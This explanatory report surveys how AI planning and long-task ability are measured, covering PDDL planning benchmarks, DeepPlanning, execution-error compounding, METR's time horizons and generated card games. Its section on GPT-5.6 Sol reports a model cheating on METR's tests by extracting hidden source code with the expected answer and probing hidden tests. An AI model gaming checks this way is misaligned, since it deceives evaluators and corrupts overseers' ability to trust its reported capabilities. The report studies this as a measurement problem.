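A checking program such as VAL, which planning researchers have used since 2003, takes the starting facts and goes through the plan step by step, confirming that each action's preconditions hold and then updating the facts. If a plan includes driving straight from the warehouse to the shop at step 3, VAL rejects it there and reports that the road is missing. If a plan leaves out step 5, all its actions are possible but the coats never leave the truck, so it fails too. A plan that starts with a drive to the shop and back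 is valid but two steps longer than necessary, and most tests accept it.

Classical planners are programs that read the same two files and search for a plan. Most decide where to search next using a heuristic, a quick estimate of how many steps remain from a given state. Researchers use these planners as a baseline for language models.

### The claim that language models cannot plan

Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues published PlanBench, the best-known early set of such tests, in 2023. Many of its tasks come from Blocksworld, in which a hand moves one block at a time to turn one arrangement of towers into another. According to *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), models in PlanBench and a companion study wrote plans that often looked plausible but failed when checked, especially when the researchers disguised the names of actions and objects.

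In a 2024 position paper, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argued that language models can't plan but can help with planning. They proposed LLM-Modulo, in which a model suggests plans and external programs verify them. Two other results supported this division of labour. A model's plans got worse when it criticised them itself, but improved with a reliable external checker. Prompting a model to reason in writing before it answered helped in Blocksworld only if the prompt closely fitted the kind of problem.

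The renaming results mattered to this argument because names make no difference to a classical planner. If a random string replaces every "stack" in both files, the possible moves and the shortest plan stay the same. A model that then fails must have been relying partly on what the words mean, or on its memory of similar problems. According to *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), the early models' performance collapsed completely after this kind of renaming.

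In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older Alibaba model, the same 40 Blocksworld tasks five times, each time with more of the action and fact names replaced by meaningless ones. The model solved 67.5% of the tasks with the original names, 47.5% with half of them replaced and 40% with all of them replaced. It never declined to answer, but it wrote more impossible or garbled actions as more names were replaced. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 40 tasks. Its cause is also unclear, since the model may have recalled less from training, or it may have reasoned as before but lost track more easily of what each name stood for.

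### Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp's 360 tasks

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested whether the 2023 conclusion still held. They extended the comparison to newer models in 2026. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest between planning programs, and generated 45 new tasks in each to reduce the risk that models had seen the answers in training. Many of the tasks are far larger than those in PlanBench, where Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and shortest plans of at most 16 steps. The new set goes up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

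Each model received the two files for its task, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it couldn't write and run a search program. VAL checked the answers. Three classical planners attempted the same tasks with limits of 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205, one more than LAMA, the planner that earlier studies of language models often used for comparison. Of the older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 probably did so much better than these models because it was trained on problems that require reasoning.

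| Domain (45 tasks each) | What the plan must do | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange towers of blocks | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | Paint a floor pattern with several robots | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
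| Rovers | Share out sampling and photography among planetary rovers | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to marked squares | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | Deliver packages with several vehicles | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total (360) | | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's lead comes from two domains, Childsnack and Spanner, where it solved 89 tasks to the planner's 53. In the other six domains combined, it solved 156 to the planner's 181. Corrêa and colleagues observe that language models do particularly well where the same pattern of actions repeats, as in Childsnack, where each child needs a sandwich. Repetition can slow a planner, which may search through many plans that differ only in which identical sandwich goes to which child.

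The models did poorly in Rovers and Sokoban. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved about a third of those tasks, and even LAMA beat them in both domains. Neither domain is well suited to a fixed routine. In Rovers, the plan has to coordinate several machines with separate routes. In Sokoban, the agent can push boxes but can't pull them, so a single push into a corner can make the goal unreachable many moves before anything else goes wrong. This makes Sokoban more like the shop's problem with the winter coats than Spanner is.

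When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, GPT-5 fell to 152 and GPT-4.1 solved none. Among the models trained for reasoning, the drop ranged from 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 41% for DeepSeek-R1. Each model had one attempt per task, and the results for single domains give some idea of how much luck affects the scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with meaningful ones, and the earlier Gemini 3 Pro did the same in Blocksworld, although renaming shouldn't make a task easier. With swings of that size in a single domain, an overall lead of 11 tasks is weak evidence that Gemini is the better planner, but there is much stronger evidence that it is now in the same class.

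Disguising a domain works only if the model doesn't recognise it. In its reasoning, which Google lets users read, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, for example recognising a grid with pushable objects as Sokoban. It never identified the other four domains. By the figures in the table, it lost seven tasks overall in each group. If it had depended on remembered solutions, it should have lost many more in the domains it didn't recognise. It may still have learned general methods for these domains in training, since planning researchers have published on several of them for decades.

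The comparison doesn't control for computing power. The classical planners ran on one processor core and typically finished within seconds on tasks they could solve. DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of GPU memory to run, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used all 65,536 of its allowed reasoning tokens on one task. Corrêa and colleagues say the language models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners.

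A sound classical planner returns either a valid plan or nothing, but a language model can return an invalid plan that looks like its valid ones. Kambhampati and colleagues' advice to run a model's plans through a checker therefore still holds, even though later results have made their claim about planning outdated.

### Any plan and the shortest plan

All of these scores count any valid plan as a success. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, and Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at it.

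The length of a valid plan is a poor measure of how far ahead a model has looked. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from scratch, which always works and takes careful bookkeeping but almost no search. GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps in Miconic, where a lift can always succeed by carrying one passenger at a time. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues note that in their own tasks, long plans can repeat a simple pattern, while short Blocksworld plans may require more thought because one subgoal interferes with another.

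*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 frequently found the shortest possible plan on Blocksworld tasks where the planner LAMA produced longer ones, until the tasks became so complex that the model began to fail intermittently. But LAMA's designers prioritized speed over short plans, so this result is weak evidence of how Gemini 3 compares with planners built to find the shortest plan.

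Newer models have taken a harder version of this test. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (2026) asked seven models for the shortest complete solution to the same sliding puzzles, without tools or feedback, and gave each model three attempts per board. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 100% on its measures of execution and coordination, so they would have tied if the test had asked only for a working solution. Their solutions averaged about 8, 10 and 13 moves longer than the shortest, respectively. GPT-5.6 Sol, a slightly older OpenAI model, averaged 28 extra moves.

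A perfect score on one kind of puzzle also does not carry over to others. *MindTopo* (2026) tests models on spatial properties such as enclosure, order and knots, using some tasks that require reasoning and others that require planning. GPT-6 Astra again came first, but averaged only 60% on reasoning and 50% on planning. All the models did worse on planning, by very different amounts. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 on reasoning (19.9% against 18.6%) but lower on planning (5.4% against 8.0%).

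A language model can also help find a shortest plan without writing the plan itself. In *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a heuristic for a whole domain and a proof that the heuristic never overestimates the number of steps remaining. A search that uses such a heuristic properly can't return a longer plan when a shorter one exists. A proof-checking program verifies the proof, and a planner does the search. Across thirteen domains, LeanPlan solved more tasks than Scorpion, a leading classical planner, including tasks with up to 57 times as many objects as those used to develop the heuristics. This approach is close to what Kambhampati and colleagues recommended in 2024, and the results measure the combined system rather than the model's own ability to plan.

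### Trips and shopping carts

A PDDL task gives the model every relevant fact in a few pages, whereas someone planning a holiday has to find the facts first and deal with conflicting constraints. For example, a cheaper hotel may be so far from the museum that the journey leaves too little time for the afternoon's plans.

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on problems of this kind. In its 120 travel tasks, available in both Chinese and English, an agent gets a request such as a birthday trip with a budget and a preferred type of hotel. It searches a database of trains, flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, with about 7,700 records per task, and writes a minute-by-minute itinerary with all the costs. In the 120 shopping tasks, it fills a cart with products that meet the customer's wishes at the lowest total price. Coupons complicate this because choosing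 a more expensive item can sometimes unlock a discount that makes the whole cart cheaper. The agent discovers some constraints only while searching, such as an attraction being closed on the chosen day. It can make up to 400 calls to its search tools on each task.

A language model first puts the itinerary into a standard format, and then a program does the scoring. An itinerary gets partial credit on eight practical dimensions, such as opening hours, travel times and correct sums, and a separate mark for meeting all the traveller's wishes. It counts as correct only if it passes everything, and a shopping cart counts as correct only if it exactly matches the single best answer.

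In January 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, got 35.0% of the trips and 54.2% of the carts completely right, for an average of 44.6%. With reasoning switched off it averaged 4.5%. Its partial scores on travel were much higher, at 88.5% on the practical dimensions and 83.3% on the traveller's wishes. Zhang and colleagues interpret the gap between these scores and the 35.0% as a failure to fit correct parts into a coherent whole. But independent errors would produce a similar gap. If the model got each of the eight dimensions right 88.5% of the time and the wishes right 83.3% of the time, all independently, about 31% of itineraries would be perfect, which is close to GPT-5.2's 35.0%.

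Alibaba's Qwen team updated the online leaderboard for its *DeepPlanning* test in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with an average of 58.9%, and got 61.5% of the trips completely right. Its partial scores on travel were slightly lower than GPT-5.2's, so its errors must have been concentrated in fewer trips. The update also corrected the answers to some shopping tasks, which raised GPT-5.2's shopping score from 54.2% to 61.4% and lowered GPT-5's from 44.2% to 42.1%. A gap of a few points between two models on the shopping tasks is therefore weak evidence that one is better. The top score rose quickly between January and March, and the March table predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so it probably understates what current models can do.

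Zhang and colleagues classified the errors in 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5, 80 on travel tasks and 60 on shopping tasks. One run could contain several errors.

- The largest group consisted of failures to make the whole plan fit together, with 101 in travel and 52 in shopping. Activities overlapped, for example, or the agent missed the cheapest combination of items and coupons.
- Agents overlooked constraints that the customer hadn't mentioned, as when one tried to book four seats on a flight with two left. There were 86 such errors in travel and 21 in shopping.
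- Some agents never looked up a fact they needed, often the travel time between two places. Others found the right fact and then miscopied it, turning a price of 100 yuan into 150.

These categories cover more than planning. The first includes choosing similar restaurants several days in a row, which shows inattention to variety more than an inability to look ahead. The last includes errors of diligence and copying, which could also spoil a task that requires no planning. A low DeepPlanning score is good evidence that an agent will produce unreliable itineraries, but DeepPlanning doesn't isolate planning as well as a PDDL test does.

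The travel half of the test also requires more long-term planning than the shopping half. A hotel booked for the first night of a seven-day trip limits what the traveller can do and spend later, and scores fell as trips grew from two days to seven. Filling a shopping cart mostly requires choosing the right combination of items, and the order of the choices hardly matters. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest shopping score in March, 61.6%, but got only 5.9% of the trips right.

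### Planning without acting

An agent in charge of the clothes shop would face difficulties that these tests leave out. A PDDL file states every relevant fact, but the shop's agent can't know in advance how many coats customers will want in November. DeepPlanning hides facts until the agent looks them up, but they don't change after that. Neither test includes other parties who react, such as a traveller who takes the last seats while the agent compares hotels, or a rival shop that responds to a price cut. The tasks also end when the agent delivers the plan, so it never has to cope with a late train or with its own small errors building up as it carries out the plan.

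Most of the tests also assume that a plan exists. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included ten impossible tasks among their fifty, such as a delivery to a city whose only truck they had removed. The four models they tested, two from OpenAI and two from Google, recognised that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts at these tasks. In nearly all the others, they gave a plan that couldn't work. They called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts at the solvable tasks.

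The same study compared writing a complete plan with acting step by step. In the first version, the model read a description of the task in ordinary English and wrote out the plan. In the second, it worked as an agent, using tools to look up the situation and take one action at a time, and an impossible action ended the run. Every model did worse as an agent, even though an agent could read the task, write the whole plan first and then follow it. The best combination of model and method solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks by writing a plan, and the best agent solved 40%.

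Most failed runs ended with an action that wasn't possible then. The instructions advised agents to check the current state when unsure, but they did so before only 7% of their actions. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents kept committing to actions before they had a complete plan. If so, the models failed to use an ability they had shown on paper, which is the kind of gap Everitt and colleagues try to measure.

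The four models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were old by 2026. The researchers chose them because the prompting methods being tested were designed for models without built-in reasoning. Newer models may therefore lose less performance when they switch from planning to acting. The test also put the agents at a disadvantage by ending a run at the first impossible action, whereas many real systems would return an error message and let them try again.

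## Tests of whether models can carry out a long plan

A good plan fails if the agent makes a serious mistake while carrying it out, and a longer plan gives it more chances to do so. To test execution separately from planning, researchers give a model the plan and count how many steps it follows correctly. METR's time horizon is a broader measure, which tracks how agents' success falls as whole software tasks get longer.

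### How errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and a single wrong step ruins the task. It completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$, so the number of steps it can complete with probability $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
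| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can complete. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that progress can therefore look slower than it is. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long. If running the clothes shop for a year took 3,000 actions and any mistake caused failure, an agent would need to make no more than one error in about 4,300 actions to have an even chance of success.

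Most mistakes in a shop are not fatal, but the formula assumes that the agent never recovers from an error and that errors are independent. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of those errors, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and the 50% length rises from 69 steps to about 693. Some errors can't be repaired, such as missing the September date for ordering coats.

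Errors can also cluster in certain tasks. If an agent is right on 99.99% of steps in half its tasks and on 98% of steps in the other half, its average accuracy is still about 99%, but its 50% length is about 195 steps rather than 69. At that length, it completes nearly all of the easier tasks and almost none of the harder ones. If an agent's error rate rises during a task, the formula overstates how far it will get.

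### A plan the model only has to follow

Sinha and colleagues designed a test in which the error rate rises. They give the model a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. If "shirt" is 12 and "glove" is −30, the correct totals are 12 and then −18. The test isolates execution because the model is given both the plan, which is the list of words, and all the knowledge it needs, which is in the dictionary.

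In the first experiment, each turn had one word, and the models had to answer immediately without writing out their reasoning. The seven models came from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3 families and had between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Five of the seven almost always got the first turn right. But after 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

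Larger models completed more steps before failing, although all but the smallest could already do a single step. The extra size must have made them more reliable at each step.

### Self-conditioning

Accuracy fell from turn to turn, and Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations. The growing text might have made the task harder regardless of its content, or the models' own mistakes might have caused more mistakes. To distinguish between these, they edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

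Both explanations were partly right. With an error-free record, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the record rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because much of a model's training is predicting the most likely next piece of text, and a list full of wrong totals makes another wrong total more likely. Self-conditioning differs from goal drift because the model keeps doing the assigned task, only less accurately.

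Scale helped with only one of the two effects. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but their accuracy still fell when it contained errors.

Reasoning before answering made more difference. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which may explain the result. The training may also have made them less likely to continue a pattern. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step or to check their answers did not remove the effect.

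Deleting old turns from the record reduced self-conditioning in models that don't reason before answering. A harness could do the same for a working agent, but it might delete something useful.

Reasoning also let models take many more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions when it had to answer directly, while DeepSeek-R1, the version that reasons before answering, completed over 100. Sinha and colleagues then searched for the longest list of words that each leading model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column of the table gives the error rate per step that each result implies, calculated with the formula.

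| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These rates include only errors that affected the final total, since a model that reasons in writing can correct itself before it answers. All four models date from 2025. Three 2026 models scored perfectly on execution in the sliding-puzzle test, although each was carrying out its own solution rather than one it was given.

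Adding numbers is a much narrower task than running a shop, where several choices may be equally good and an agent can depart from a plan without being wrong. Sinha and colleagues therefore regard success on their test as necessary for completing long real-world tasks, but not sufficient. They also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, in which agents did simulated household chores, answered research questions or shopped online.

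### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, a few months before Sinha and colleagues published their results, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple released *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ discs takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so five discs take 31 moves and ten take 1,023. Models solved the small versions but failed completely on the large ones, which the Apple researchers interpreted as a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

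Sinha and colleagues reply that the models must have known the correct plan, because they followed it for many moves before going wrong, and that the failures were in execution. The arithmetic allows for this. A model with a 99% chance of getting each move right would solve the five-disc puzzle 73% of the time and the ten-disc puzzle about once in 29,000 attempts, even if it understood both equally well.

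The Apple researchers also put the solution procedure in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same problem size. They saw this as further evidence of weak reasoning. The result is at least as consistent with failures of execution, because a model that already knows the procedure gains little from seeing it in the prompt.

In River Crossing, another of their puzzles, a small boat has to carry several pairs of people across a river under rules about who may be left with whom. A model that made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi went wrong after about four in River Crossing. Small errors had little time to add up over four moves, so the model had probably not found a plan. The Tower of Hanoi may also have appeared far more often in its training data, since many programming textbooks include the procedure for solving it.

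A reply by Alex Lawsen raised two problems with the test. Some of the larger River Crossing puzzles had no solution, and writing out every move of a large Tower of Hanoi solution could exceed the models' output limit. When Lawsen instead asked models to write a short program that prints the moves, their programs were correct. This is good evidence that the models had learned the procedure, but not that they could have carried it out move by move.

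The dispute shows why it is useful to know where the first error occurs. A mistake after many correct moves suggests that the model failed in execution, while an early mistake suggests that it had no workable plan. This check can mislead in puzzles with dead ends, where a model following a bad plan may make only permitted moves until it gets stuck.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced its time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. Agents usually have to work out what to do as well as do it, so the measure combines planning with execution.

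METR first pays skilled professionals to complete most of the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For other tasks it relies on estimates. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes as a regression on the logarithm of human time. One way to write the curve is

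$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the formula gives exactly one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the work would take a capable person who is new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions.

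METR counts work as one long task only if it can't easily be split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

The 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some later points on METR's chart: about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fit for models released since 2023 has a doubling time of about 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158).

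A tenfold increase in time horizon may take more improvement in ability at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises in step with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By Lee's figures, leading models took 21 months to get from 4 minutes to 40, then 14 months to get from 40 minutes to 12 hours, a range where longer tasks were harder for them. If Fithian is right, ability grew faster in the later period than it appears to on METR's chart.

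*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. If so, assuming that agents can't recover from mistakes leaves out much of what has improved. Recovery may also be easier in METR's tasks than in real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones, which notes that very few of its tasks punish mistakes and none involve other autonomous agents. A long time horizon is therefore not evidence that an agent could anticipate a rival's prices.

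### Higher reliability and the constant-failure-rate model

METR also reports the length of task that an agent completes 80% of the time, which is much shorter. For Claude Mythos Preview, the chart puts the 50% horizon at about 16 hours, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the 80% horizon as 4 hours. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and shows little about reliability, which he considers the main problem with these systems. In response to requests for a 99% figure, METR says that it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects a similar trend at higher reliability because the 50% and 80% trends are similar.

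In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simpler way to read the data. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, as the quantity of a radioactive substance does:

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

This is the step formula with minutes of human work in place of steps. Ord suggests that it applies because a long task contains many parts and the agent fails if it gets any of them wrong. Under this formula, every agent's 80% horizon should be about 32% of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about 1.4%. For Claude Mythos Preview, this gives an 80% horizon of about 5 hours, close to the reported 4 hours.

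The next table compares this model with a logistic curve that passes through 50% at 16 hours and 80% at 4 hours.

| Human time for the task | Success, constant failure rate | Success, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 99% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 160 hours | 0.1% | 9% |

The two curves nearly agree on tasks of up to 16 hours, so results on those tasks provide little evidence about which is right. On a task that takes a person four working weeks, the logistic curve gives a success rate about 90 times as high as the other curve does.

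Some of METR's results suggest that one failure rate does not fit every task. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a single constant failure rate and six attempts at each task, it should have succeeded every time or failed every time on fewer than one task in ten. The agent evidently could do some tasks and not others, and task length explained only part of the difference.

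In research work inside OpenAI, agents' success also falls more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the second group took twice as long on average, a constant failure rate would give about 21%. For March, the same calculation gives about 5%, but OpenAI estimated 13%. Success also varied with the kind of work, at 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% for those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

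Ord's model is still useful as a rough guide to how much shorter a task must be for an agent to complete it reliably, but it's a poor basis for ruling out success on very long tasks, because an agent with a low average success rate may be reliable at some of them. For real research tasks at OpenAI and Google, Naam estimates 80% horizons of only about 16 and 9 minutes, so the kind of task may matter more than the choice of curve.

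### The ceiling of the task set

METR can estimate an agent's time horizon well only if its task set includes tasks that the agent usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee reports that METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task set.

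Adding longer tasks takes a lot of work because someone has to measure how long people need to complete them. When METR (2026) released its current task set in January, it had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take at least eight hours. The trend was also sensitive to the mix of tasks.

In November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker where a task needs judgement. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models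 may be able to handle the number of steps in such a task and still fail because they can't tell a good idea from a poor one.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and cheating

A time horizon also depends on whether the agent does the task as its designers intended. METR found this in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one case GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it submitted work in progress built to reveal what the hidden tests checked.

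METR (2026) worked out the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every 129 days, time horizons would take about a year and a half to grow by that much.

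METR usually counts cheating as failure, which measures how often the agent completes the task as intended. But the agent might have been able to complete some of the tasks it cheated on honestly, so 11.3 hours may understate its ability. Counting cheating as success measures how often the agent can get the scoring program to award a pass by any means. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

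METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. It also notes that the wording of the prompt and the task can change how often a model cheats, so the same model might get a different horizon if its instructions discouraged cheating more effectively.

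The problem affects more than one model. According to Metavert, METR reviewed runs that its programs had scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

An agent that hunts for the answer key may be very capable and persistent, but it is using its abilities to raise its score rather than to do the work. Everitt and colleagues' approach of estimating ability separately would help, provided the agent cannot cheat on the separate tests. Similarly, if a shop owner's agent could edit the bank statement, a high balance on 31 December would no longer show whether the agent could run a shop.

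## Tests of strategic reasoning in games

Researchers usually test strategic reasoning with games. The strongest models now play new card games almost perfectly, at least when the games are small enough for a computer to calculate perfect play. There is much less evidence that a model can work out how a particular opponent plays and take advantage of it.

### Why researchers use games

A game has exact rules and a score, so nobody has to judge whether a move was wise. Researchers can also change one thing at a time, such as the opponent, while keeping the cards the same. Early successes came from systems built for a single game. Meta's Cicero, presented in 2022, combined a language model with strategic reasoning to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, at a human level. By 2024, researchers were testing general-purpose models on fixed collections of games such as GTBench.

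Well-known games have two weaknesses as tests. First, their solutions are probably in the models' training data, so a model can repeat a published strategy without working it out. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, cite two other 2026 studies of this problem. In one, models did far worse when researchers replaced famous games with randomly generated payoff tables. In the other, models kept playing the strategy that suited the original game after researchers changed its payoffs to move the equilibrium. Second, strong models soon reach the top score on a fixed set of games, so their scores no longer distinguish them.

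A model can also lose because it misapplies the rules, but this has become less of a problem. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave four models the formal rules of 35 games and asked them what the position would be after a given move. Gemini 2.5 Pro, already an old model by then, gave a completely correct answer in over 95% of cases.

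### Card games made to order

GENSTRAT, the system by Shadarevian and colleagues that generates new card games, addresses both weaknesses. Each is a two-player, zero-sum game in which players bet chips and see only some of the cards. A program picks the deck, the betting rounds and extras such as auctions, then writes the rulebook. It rejects games that run too long or favour one seat. It accepted 2,000 games from 12,351 attempts, and Shadarevian and colleagues chose 50 that differed from one another as much as possible.

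In one of these games, each player gets three cards from a deck of eight and puts 3 of their 10 chips into the pot. Between two rounds of betting, each player may peek at one of the opponent's cards, at a 50% risk of paying a chip. At the end, the higher total wins, with a pair of jacks adding 3 points and each king subtracting 3. A model can't have memorised the solution to a game like this, but it can use its general knowledge of poker, which the test allows.

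### How much depends on later play, and how much on the opponent

Shadarevian and colleagues measure every game on five axes. Three are how many distinct situations a player can meet, how much a player gains by considering their own hidden cards, and how much a player loses by choosing slightly wrong. The other two come closest to separating planning from strategic reasoning within a single game. Temporal contingency is how much the best action depends on how the rest of the deal unfolds, and opponent dependence is how much it depends on who the opponent is. The estimates for all five come from simulated play between simple, mostly random strategies, so language models' results don't affect them.

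Suppose a player must either bet or check (stay in without betting), and the rest of the deal can go one of two equally likely ways. The table shows the player's net gain in chips.

| | Future A | Future B |
|---|---|---|
| Bet | 4 | −2 |
| Check | 0 | 2 |

Both actions earn 1 chip on average, but betting is better by 4 in future A and worse by 4 in future B. The variation in these payoffs has three sources: one action may be better on average, one future may be luckier on average, and the advantage of one action over the other may change with the future. Temporal contingency is the third source's share of the total:

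$$\frac{V_{\text{interaction}}}{V_{\text{action}} + V_{\text{future}} + V_{\text{interaction}}}$$

In the example, the three variances are 0, 1 and 4, so the share is 80%. If betting instead earned 4 or 0 and checking earned 2 or −2, betting would be better by 2 in either future, so the share would be zero. A game's score is the average over the decisions that come up in simulated play.

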